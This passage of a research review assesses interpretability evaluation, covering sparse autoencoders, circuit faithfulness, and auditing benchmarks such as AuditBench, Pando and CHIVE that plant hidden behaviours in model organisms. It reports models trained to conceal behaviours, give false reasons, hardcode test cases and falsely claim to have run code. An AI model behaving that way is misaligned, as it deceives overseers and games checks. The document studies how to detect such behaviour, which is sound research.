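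On this test with Llama, features from sparse autoencoders scored 64%, while selecting among the ordinary dimensions of the model's activity scored 68%. The sparse autoencoders also scored lower in the other 11 comparisons in Arad and colleagues' tables. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn a direction for the variable, reached 75%. These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders to find a variable that researchers can already name. They are weaker evidence about how well sparse autoencoders serve their original purpose of finding features nobody has thought of.

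In the shared task, one team raised the continent score to 84% by adding a nonlinear step to distributed alignment search. A more complex nonlinear version reached 83%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not contain, because the method itself learns to compute the variable.

SAEBench, also from 2025, compares sparse autoencoders more broadly. Researchers had mostly judged them by how accurately they reconstruct a layer's activity and how few active features they need to do so. SAEBench uses eight measures, including whether features separate different concepts and whether switching them off removes specific knowledge. Its makers trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders and found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. Reconstruction scores also do not rule out some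 of the failures that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such as duplicate features and features that change when training is repeated with a different random seed. Researchers need a separate test to determine whether features help an auditor find a hidden behaviour.

### Replacing the rest changes the circuit's surroundings

The parts of a circuit receive signals from outside it. The standard test replaces everything around the circuit and assumes that the circuit still works the same way. Geng and colleagues asked whether the altered signals can make the test give a higher score to the worse of two circuits of the same size.

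In one study, researchers started from the published circuits for four language-model tasks and the ten circuits from InterpBench. They made rival circuits of the same size by replacing some of the parts or connections, from a single one up to 75%, with others. For each pair of circuits, they measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as how close each circuit's output probabilities were to the model's. They then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 new prompts or, for a task about comparing years, how often it gave a correct answer. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness gave such answers less often.

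The language-model tasks gave 50,535 pairs of edited circuits. Their counts work out as follows:

| Replacement used for faithfulness | Misranked pairs | Misranked by at least 5 points of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Activity from another prompt | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Average activity | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% |

Replacing activity with zero is risky. On the task about years, it misranked 53% of pairs of circuits, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by 26 points on average. Resampling is much safer and rarely led to serious mistakes.

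The paper's main figures concern circuits that four automated methods found. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of these circuits, depending on the method. But the average loss was only 1 to 2 points of agreement. Each of the 100 prompts was run with three replacements, so one point is about three answers in 300, and some of the reversals could be sampling error.

Others may come from comparing two different measures. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives "Mary" 49% and another gives her 95%. The first is much closer to the model's probabilities but ranks "John" higher, so it scores better on faithfulness and the second scores better on agreement. The second isn't obviously the better explanation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ. They also measure agreement under resampling, so their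 standard for a better circuit itself depends on results obtained with the rest of the network altered.

Their most direct evidence for the effect of surroundings comes from 100 persistent misrankings. They restored some of the signals outside the two circuits to their values in the intact model and recomputed faithfulness. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

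This shows that the ranking can depend on a few outside signals. It is weaker evidence that restoration corrects rankings, because the search tried up to 50 sets per case and needed only one to work. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses their order. Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new metric, since restored signals may supply information that the circuit cannot compute. They leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting it.

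### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

A circuit can score well by performing the task correctly, even where the model fails. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, and it gave the wrong name on 884. A circuit that always gave the right name would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

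Zhang and colleagues measured agreement separately on prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. The table shows the IOI results when average activity is used as the replacement. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output, while Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
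|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

EAP-IG's circuit kept the most errors, but it was also much larger than the other automated ones, with 6,498 connections against 402 for ACDC.

The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. On hard science questions, 38% of the examples used to find circuits in the model Gemma were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and only 54.4% of errors. Part of the gap arises because errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can flip. On the same questions, one circuit in Llama reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors. On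 IOI, the gap remained even when errors were compared with equally close correct answers. One exception was an EAP-IG circuit on the Python task, which reproduced a slightly larger share of errors than of correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the missing errors by searching for heads to add to the hand-found IOI circuit. They tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. With 63 additions, each a head at a particular word position, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%.

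They also found out what some of the added heads do by replacing the information these heads took from the object word with information from the same sentence about a "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly recovered errors. The object being given thus influences which person the model names, which the original circuit could not show.

A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 can do the task at all may reasonably leave such influences out, but a circuit that gets the answer right can't explain why a model failed. Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing a model's errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation of its behaviour, since two different mechanisms can make the same mistakes.

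### Backups and shared parts

The standard test shows whether a circuit is enough for the behaviour, as x1 was in the earlier "or" model, but not whether it is necessary. In GPT-2, for example, backup name movers become active when the main ones are disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disabling the main group lowered the preference for the right name by only 0.14, while disabling the backups lowered it by 0.74. When they stopped later parts from compensating, the main group's effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' effect fell to 0.60.

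They therefore add two measures. The first is how much of the behaviour is lost when the circuit is disabled. The second is that loss minus the average loss on other tasks. If disabling an IOI circuit removes 0.9 of the model's performance on IOI, and 0.5 and 0.3 on two other tasks, the second measure is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

The second measure detects circuits made of general-purpose parts. On Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on removal for four of five tasks, but for three tasks, removing its circuits did more damage elsewhere than to the task they were meant to explain. The results give less support for JuntaLearner. With one fixed setting per model, it averaged 0.48 on specificity, only slightly above the 0.47 for testing each head separately.

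### Is there one correct circuit?

Backups suggest that several circuits can pass the same test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how different such circuits can be. They gave five language models a copying task in which the model should produce D after reading A B C D and later A B C. They drew the words from common, rare or intermediate parts of the vocabulary and ran ACDC three times for each model in each of five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

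The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but circuits found on one kind of word also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same kind of word also gave different circuits, so different connections alone don't show that the model handles rare words in its own way. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use separate parts for two rules, and the tests detected the separation.

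Many evaluations would have hidden this result because they keep every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit, even if the method selected only one. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Keeping all outgoing connections was correct for running InterpBench's reference circuits, which are defined as sets of parts. But when a circuit is defined as a set of connections, this approach tests a larger circuit than the one reported.

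*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect many different circuits to account for the same output. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with network size that some must produce almost the same output while sharing few connections. The proof assumes that contributions to the output add up roughly linearly near the input and that the model's decision is not a near tie.

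Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on how they are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs, with the proof rules fixed and the names and distractors randomised. They compared circuits from an ordinary model and from one with 75% of its weights held at zero. The circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. Their lists of the ten most important attention heads overlapped much more, but that overlap depended on how the software broke ties. In the extreme case where all 128 heads in a layer tie, always taking the first ten would make any two models look identical, while picking ten at random for each model would give them less than one head in common on average.

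Some of their conclusions were better supported. Circuits for proofs that combine several rules contained parts missing from the circuits for single rules. Disabling these parts in the sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on the simple ones. This conclusion is about what the parts do, so it doesn't require the circuit to be unique.

A network performs one definite computation on each input, but generally no single small circuit is the correct summary of it. A benchmark with one reference circuit may therefore penalise a valid alternative. In one InterpBench model, the built-in circuit matched the model's answers on 97.8% of prompts, while circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG averaged 100%. These circuits may contain the built-in mechanism in another form or use a different mechanism, and matching answers are not enough to determine which.

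### Auditing a circuit claim

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose checklists that the research community would keep revising. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed. Under the draft guidelines, researchers would test on held-out and altered prompts, use full or random samples instead of favourable examples, report negative cases, and run the method on a null case such as a random network. For circuits, they add that replacement activity should come from several kinds of prompt and that removing any single part should make the circuit perform worse.

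The last requirement can mislead when a network has backups. As in the "or" model, removing one of two interchangeable heads changes nothing, so the check would reject a circuit that correctly includes both. It tests whether a circuit is as small as possible, so a circuit can pass while omitting the backup.

The experiments on errors and extraction suggest more specific details to report. Zhang and colleagues want researchers to report every circuit's size, replacement rule, and agreement on correct and wrong answers at several sizes fixed in advance. Sheng and Fu want authors to state which kind of circuit they extracted and how they compared it with others. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, so that readers can see which parts of the circuit are stable.

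Lan and colleagues say that a checklist should not be treated as proof of quality. Their proposal is still a call for guidelines and does not yet include a test of whether audits catch more mistakes. Such a test could use InterpBench to give auditors a mix of correct circuits and circuits with known faults, then compare how many faults they find with and without the checklist.

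## Testing explanations of language models with planted behaviours and prompt edits

Several recent benchmarks test whether explanation tools help an auditor learn how a model behaves by studying its internal parts. They give a tool to an investigator, usually another language model, and measure whether the investigator gets better at finding a hidden behaviour or predicting what the model being studied will do. These tests resemble the prediction studies with people described earlier, but an AI agent can repeat them thousands of times.

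These benchmarks still need correct answers to check explanations against. Some get them from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known, usually undesirable, behaviour. For others, researchers edit a prompt, run the model again and record whether its behaviour changed.

### Finding a hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights. One version always flatters the user. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic but behaves normally with everyone else. A third is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation.

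There are four models for each of the 14 behaviours, 56 in total. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations, and two from invented documents about a model that behaves this way. Within each pair, the models then had different kinds of training against admitting the behaviour, one stronger than the other.

The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It can chat freely with the model under investigation and use one extra tool. At the end, it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges that one of them is right. The judge is told the true behaviour, so its task is easier than rating faithfulness from the explanation alone. Each tool's success rate is based on 896 runs, with 16 runs per model.

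Four kinds of tool use the model's internal activity:

- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions, in plain words, about another model's internal activity.
- The **logit lens** converts the activity in a middle layer into words, as if that layer were the last one.
- **Steering** adds a fixed pattern to the activity while the model writes. The pattern might be the difference between the activity for an honest answer and for a dishonest one.
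- A **sparse autoencoder** lists the features that are active.

The other tools work only with text. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text without the chat format. Each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once.

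| Tool added to chat | Uses internal activity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Most of the best tool's lead comes from the models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with weaker concealment training and 82.6% on those with stronger. Its overall average is 58.0% and the four groups are equal in size, so its average on the models trained on conversations must be only (4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%. Continuing plain text is close to what the document-trained models were trained to do, which probably makes them repeat their training text, but an auditor can't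 count on a real model doing the same.

The tools that use internal activity also did best on document-trained models. When those models had the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on the others. On the hardest group, models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

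Results for single behaviours can make a tool look better than it is. On one document-trained model, the agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. Scaffolded prefilling needs no access to the model's internals, so a paper that left out its result would overstate the benefit of such access.

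A planted behaviour is a usable reference only if the training worked. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every Llama model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama. They also released smaller versions based on another model, Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on seven of these, selected by how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with the original Qwen3-14B. Anyone who uses the smaller versions should repeat this check, because missing a behaviour that the model hardly shows is not a fault in the tool being tested.

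### When the agent cannot use the evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent. In one test, a judge who knows the hidden behaviour reads each output of a tool and decides whether it is strong evidence of that behaviour. The tool passes on a model if at least 10% of its outputs count as strong evidence. Some tools that did well in such tests didn't help the agent, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap.

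One reason is that evidence is easier to recognise when you already know the answer. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. Anyone who knows about the cheating can see the connection, but the agent, which didn't know, saw the same features and asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

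Agents also neglected some tools and relied too much on others. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never used it. When they had records of automated test conversations, they questioned the model about a third as often as they did with chat alone. The records helped them detect deference to users who are wrong, which they found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But they found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

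An AuditBench score therefore measures a tool together with the agent that uses it. The agent, Haiku 4.5, was already a small model when the benchmark appeared in February 2026, and a stronger agent might get more out of the same outputs. I think the low scores are good evidence that these tools are hard to use, but weaker evidence that their outputs contain nothing useful.

### What the model would have said anyway

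Suppose a model has learned to recommend only red cars, and a tool that reads its internal activity helps an agent discover this. If the model answers "because it is red" when the agent asks for a reason, the agent did not need the tool, even though it seems to have worked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder and introduce a benchmark to control for it.

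They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions in three settings, such as whether to buy a car. Each input has ten named fields, such as colour and horsepower. The hidden rule is a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of them. The models come in three kinds:

- Some learned only to give the decision.
- Some also learned to give the true reason.
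- Some learned to give a false reason, which names only fields that the rule ignores.

An agent sees a model's decisions on ten random inputs, sometimes with a tool's output for the same inputs. One language model writes a likely rule, and another applies it to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of the original model's decisions on those inputs that the rule predicts correctly. The table gives averages over all settings and tree sizes, with margins of error of about 2 points.

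| Information given with the ten decisions | Model gives no reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

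Asking the model for its reasons works better than any tool when those reasons are true. When the model gives no reason or a false one, gradients and relevance patching, a related method, add about 3 to 5 points. The other tools give scores close to the score for the ten decisions alone.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in the best achievable accuracy ≤ √(information / 2)

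Here "information" means what the agent can learn from the tool's output about the model's decision on a new input, beyond what it can learn from that input, the ten known decisions and the model's explanation. The gain is zero if the output adds nothing to these.

But the limit applies to an ideal agent, and real agents overlook things. Without a tool, a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the same ten decisions scored 77.1% when the model gave no reason and 78.5% when it gave a false one. The second score is almost the same as the 78.7% for relevance patching. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a decision tree, but part of the gain from gradient methods may still come from pointing the agent to patterns already visible in the ten decisions.

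There is better evidence that these methods detect real information about the model. For models that gave no reason, relevance patching raised the agent's F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%, a much larger gain than in accuracy. The agent still had to guess the cut-off values, such as how much horsepower is enough. In one setting, whether the rule used a field explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores. For the logit lens, rule use explained only 2% of the variation, while the field's identity explained 47%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read a field called "colour", whether or not colour affected the decision.

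Zhong and colleagues then had an AI coding agent try to improve on these results. The agent tested 78 variants in about 25 hours and gained only 1 or 2 points over relevance patching. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that do poorly on ten labelled fields are unlikely to work in real audits. That seems reasonable for the tools that failed, but the success of gradient methods may not carry over to real audits either, because few real behaviours depend on a handful of named fields.

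### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Behaviours that nobody planted are more realistic, but their causes are unknown. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) find these causes by experiment. Their system, CHIVE, runs a language model 30 times on each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigating agent picks out unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. Another model then checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. An investigation costs about $1 to $2.

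In one example, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = (random fraction × max, rounded down) + min

The call randomNum(10, 2) generates a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result ranges from 2 to 11. Gemma incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" prevented it. Gemma had evidently relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

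Each question in CHIVE is whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The agent's explanation is not used as the correct answer because it may be incomplete. The answer is "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by 15 or less. For example, renaming the parameters moved the error rate from 87% to 3%, so the answer is "yes". The agent also thought the "no" edits were worth trying, which makes them hard to rule out at a glance.

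To test each tool, Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The predictor could use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of the studied model's internal activity at a chosen word. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on planted behaviours. Here, for both models studied, none of them led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from two other companies and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

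The tools changed the predictor's answers, but the improvements and new mistakes cancelled out. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever how the two were connected. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. In the example above, a description might mention parameter names and number ranges without indicating that one caused the mistake about the other.

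This is the best evidence so far on natural behaviours, but it covers a narrow use of the tools. The predictor could only read the model's activity. The benchmark excludes steering because it would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to foresee. Nobody knows the highest possible score, and if reading the conversation alone already comes close to it, no tool could add much. Karvonen and colleagues also concede that anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see the result. They defend the benchmark as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

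Defenders of these tools often say the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested an explanation. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest using such guesses as a simple baseline for any claim that a tool helped find an explanation. Barez and colleagues consider it an open problem to adapt the tools so that agents benefit from them.

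### Planted hints

Researchers have mostly used planted hints to test language models' explanations of their own answers. They ask a model the same question with and without an added remark, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the remark changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. An explanation that credits the remark when the answer stays the same is wrong.

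The test needs questions where a hint changes the model's answer and questions where it doesn't. Suppose the hint changes the answer to 40 of 100 questions. A model that always says the hint changed its answer would score 100% if the test included only those 40 questions, but 40% if it included all 100.

Hint tests are easy to run and have a clear answer, but they always involve one known cause and one kind of effect. A model can learn to look for remarks about professors without getting any better at explaining itself. Someone who knows the right answers may also do well without understanding the model, because a wrong answer that matches the hint was probably caused by the hint. In CHIVE, the cause could be anything in the conversation.

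Some evidence suggests that success with hints does not transfer to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts in which a method gained 35 points with hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions. Transfer in the other direction worked better. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how CHIVE's edits would change their own behaviour, both also improved at judging whether a hint had changed their answer.

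This improvement does not show that the models can observe their own reasoning, because when two small models were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other model did. When models were trained to write full explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong.

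### Traces left by narrow training

One likely reason these tools helped with planted behaviours but not with natural ones is the way researchers make model organisms. Researchers train many of them on thousands of texts about a single subject, which changes the model's activity even when it is processing unrelated text.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this effect in 33 models. They ran each model on 10,000 ordinary web texts before and after the narrow training, and averaged the difference in activity over the first five tokens (words or parts of words). They converted this difference into words and used it to steer the model. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top word was "Culinary". When they steered a model trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and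 a quantum physicist, it offered "a cozy cat coffee".

An agent given these results identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models when it could ask them five questions, and for 82% when it could ask none. Without these results, the best agent identified the aim for 39% of the models, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can predict those texts better by always favouring words about cakes. When they removed this constant shift, the models got worse at predicting their training texts, and two of the three got better at predicting unrelated ones. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

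A tool can therefore pass a test on model organisms by detecting that the model was recently trained on a lot of text about cakes. An auditor has no such clue when a fault arises from broad training. Karvonen and colleagues explain their own negative result similarly: a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that is out of place, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt that looks normal.

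Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text into the training as possible. Adding one unrelated text for every ten on the subject greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts the agents mostly failed. But the models, especially one version of Llama, also learned the false facts less well, so a tool might fail because there was less to find.

### The same behaviour trained in different ways

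Researchers can separate these two effects only if the behaviour is equally strong in every model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) adjusted the training to achieve this. They planted three harmless behaviours: treating false claims about cakes as true, favouring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military conversations. Using two small base models and up to seven training methods, they produced 61 models.

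The most realistic method changed some of the data used in a base model's original preference training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The other methods added training afterwards. Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 "students" by training a clean model on conversations written by a model that already had the behaviour.

The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the behaviour.

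| How the model got the behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, as part of the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Student of a directly trained model | 16.3% |
| Student of a model with added preference training | 6.0% |

The same tool could look useful or nearly useless depending on how the benchmark's makers trained their models. The ranking of training methods also changed with the behaviour, the base model and the tool. Retraining one set of models with the data in a different order made little difference, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the gaps.

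Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help here. Across eight comparisons with equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, the activation oracle did clearly worse in two, clearly better in two and about the same in four. The two studies measured different things, and only the later one kept the strength of the behaviour constant. On this evidence, diluting the training data is not enough to show that a benchmark is realistic.

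These models have only about a billion parameters, and mentioning submarines is very different from deception. The effect may differ in size in larger models, but AuditBench used a much larger model and also found that success depended on training. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models that were made in many ways and show the behaviour equally strongly. They also recommend including students, which are a difficult case and need few resources to make. They found that tools generally did better when they could compare a model with its original version, but auditors do not have that version for most real models.

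### Proposals for better test models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (October 2026) argued in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that benchmark makers should check more than the planted behaviour. A good test model should show the behaviour only in the intended circumstances. It should also keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and its reasoning and internal activity should look natural on unrelated prompts.

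They measured natural reasoning by asking a language model to tell the test model's written reasoning from the original's:

naturalness = 2 × (1 − the judge's accuracy), up to a maximum of 1

A judge who guesses is right half the time, which gives a score of 1. Eighty models from Pando averaged 0.467, so the judge was right about 77% of the time. Their conversational ability had also fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Some could no longer give any reason for a decision, because they had been trained only to answer "yes" or "no".

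This damage may have affected Pando's results. Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with preference training and the same hidden rules, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered the most knowledge and conversational ability. Its poor performance in Pando may therefore be partly due to the damage, although this correlation does not establish the cause.

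Wang and colleagues recommend preference training over training on example answers, because it preserved more of the original model's abilities. They also recommend against mixing in general conversations, because doing so made the reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing, but they were addressing a different fault, the presence of readable traces. Wang and colleagues' models had hardly any such traces to begin with, so mixing could only do harm. A benchmark maker should probably check for traces first and mix in other data only if there are some.

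The third recommendation is to move the trained model part of the way back towards the original:

new weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × trained weight

If a weight was 1.0 before training and 1.5 after, q = 0.8 gives a weight of 1.4. In a medical model trained to prefer aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as in the fully trained model. It became too weak only at q = 0.6 and below. Accuracy and naturalness recovered as q fell.

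Results are mixed on whether more natural models are harder to audit. Wang and colleagues had an agent investigate 163 medical models with biases about race, gender or age. A method related to the logit lens revealed more of the racial bias in models that kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that kept more conversational ability. The criteria also assume that a realistic faulty model differs from the original only in its fault, which may not be true of faults that develop during broad training.

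Another option is to test tools on faults that other researchers have already found in released models. Kane and colleagues did this for a method of their own, which trains a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. The idea is that a model which already has the behaviour needs less training to show it openly. They measure

recovery = score after training some of the weights / score after training all of them

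An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, recovery was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours. This matches the search, but safety training may make anger and drug advice harder to teach to any model. Kane and colleagues' comparison of three models is more convincing because it tested the same behaviour in each. Gemma, which is known to express distress in long conversations, needed fewer trained weights to show it than two models not known to do so. The auditor must already suspect the behaviour to use the method, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

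## Control tests with random models and damaged explanations

Control tests can reveal some faults in an explanation method or a metric without a reference explanation. They use cases where the tester knows in advance what should happen, such as an untrained network or a deliberately damaged explanation. A method that returns the same heat map for a trained network and an untrained one cannot be describing what the trained network learned. If a metric gives a damaged explanation a better score than the original, readers should not trust its rankings of real methods.

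### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the best-known control of this kind. They computed a heat map for a trained image network, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomised the remaining layers one after another, from the top down, comparing each new map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

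Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the model's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even when every layer was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

Whether integrated gradients and gradient × input passed the randomisation test depended on how the maps were compared. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. The trained weights for the last two pixels are 3 and −2, and the random ones are 2 and 3. Gradient × input gives 0, 0, 3, −2 before randomisation and 0, 0, 2, 3 after it. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.78 if the signs are ignored and −0.33 if they are kept. The zeros come from the image, so the outline of the object remains visible whatever the weights are. In the maps for a photograph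 of a bird, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird after randomising several blocks of layers, although the correlation with signs had fallen to about zero almost at once.

### Why the test cannot rank methods

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons not to score methods by how much their maps change, with the largest change counted as best.

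The first is that noise wins. Adebayo and colleagues' measures of similarity included SSIM, which for two maps with the same average is roughly

similarity = 2 × covariance / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2)

If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6, the similarity is 0.6. A method that returns fresh random numbers has a covariance of about 0, so its similarity is also about 0, which is the best possible result. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do so well.

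The second reason is that randomising the top layers of a network leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should leave the patch blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for how often a weak group of signals outweighs a strong one in a randomised unit. For two groups of equal size, one at least ten times stronger than the other, the formula gives about 3% when the strong group's contribution is positive. In ResNet-34, an image network with connections that skip over layers, randomising one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have changed little.

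Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and LRP, which change little under randomisation, beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in a removal test that blurred patches of photographs. Several of the team helped invent LRP, and removal tests have faults of their own, so this result is not conclusive on its own, but their argument about noise doesn't depend on experiments. They conclude that the randomisation test should be used only to check whether randomisation affects an explanation, not how much.

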